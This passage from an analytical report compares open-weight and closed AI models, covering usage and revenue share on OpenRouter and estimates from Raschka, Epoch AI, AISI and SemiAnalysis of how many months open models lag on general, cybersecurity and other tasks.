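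Nobody has shown that the closed models were more reliable by that much. But Nagle and Yue's "90% of the performance" can still mean many more errors. If a closed model scores 80% and an open one 72%, the open model makes 28 errors per 100 questions and the closed model makes 20. Their main analysis also uses the lowest price any host charged, and the cheapest host may have compressed the model the most. Using the median price did not change their conclusions, but they had no data on the quality of each host's answers.

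The pattern on OpenRouter has since reversed. Mozilla reports that eight of the platform's ten most-used models by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight. Tunguz, an investor, put open-weight models' share of classifiable tokens at 69.1% in mid-2026. Habit and brand loyalty usually fade slowly, so they probably weren't the main obstacle to these users choosing open models. The change more likely came from better open models, though the mix of customers may have changed too.

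Token share also overstates how much spending has moved to open models. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, open models with 69% of the tokens would bring in about 27% of the revenue. Customers may be sending their largest jobs to cheaper models and keeping the expensive ones for work where mistakes matter more.

### How many months behind

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights came out to the first day that a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.

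By that method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it on 23 July 2024, which is the time since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. The best open model in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

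Epoch AI avoids this dependence on the date by averaging the lag over every day in a period. Its average for January to May 2026 was four months, up from three in its earlier estimate for 2023 to 2025. However, it uses a lenient rule that counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months.

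The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for particular skills, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has made its own for cybersecurity:

| Estimate | Skill | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
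| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, testing GLM-5.2 | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, testing GLM-5.2 | Longer cybersecurity tasks | About 7 months |

The same open model was further behind on longer tasks. This may be because small differences in reliability add up over many steps, or because the longer tasks need different skills.

Models that matched another model's benchmark scores have not always been as useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement when it came out in January 2025. But they think the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

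The contrast has some support, though "nobody" is an exaggeration. In one week of September 2025, DeepSeek's models brought in about $76,000 on OpenRouter, the most of any open developer's but only 2.8% of Anthropic's $2.7 million. By August 2026, the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. High volume shows that customers find open models useful, but it doesn't measure how much the work is worth or how often it has to be redone.

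Cloutier and colleagues also argue against drawing one continuous trend, because developers design each benchmark to separate the models of its time and abandon it once scores are high. They divide the history into an early period, when Llama 2 70B approached the leading models, then a reasoning period and an agent period. Closed models jump ahead at the start of each period, and open models then catch up in about half the time it took in the period before. Three periods are weak evidence for predicting the next one.

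A lag in months doesn't show how many extra mistakes a user will see, because the amount models improve in four months varies. An index can also hide large gaps on particular tasks. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts hidden in a million-token text, while the open DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. According to Epoch AI, open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests.

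Models with similar average scores can also differ in consistency, as Humanity's First Exam showed for closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have reached the level of a three-month-old Claude model on Raschka's index, but a customer would still have to find out how often it gets the same job right twice, and whether that depends on the host.
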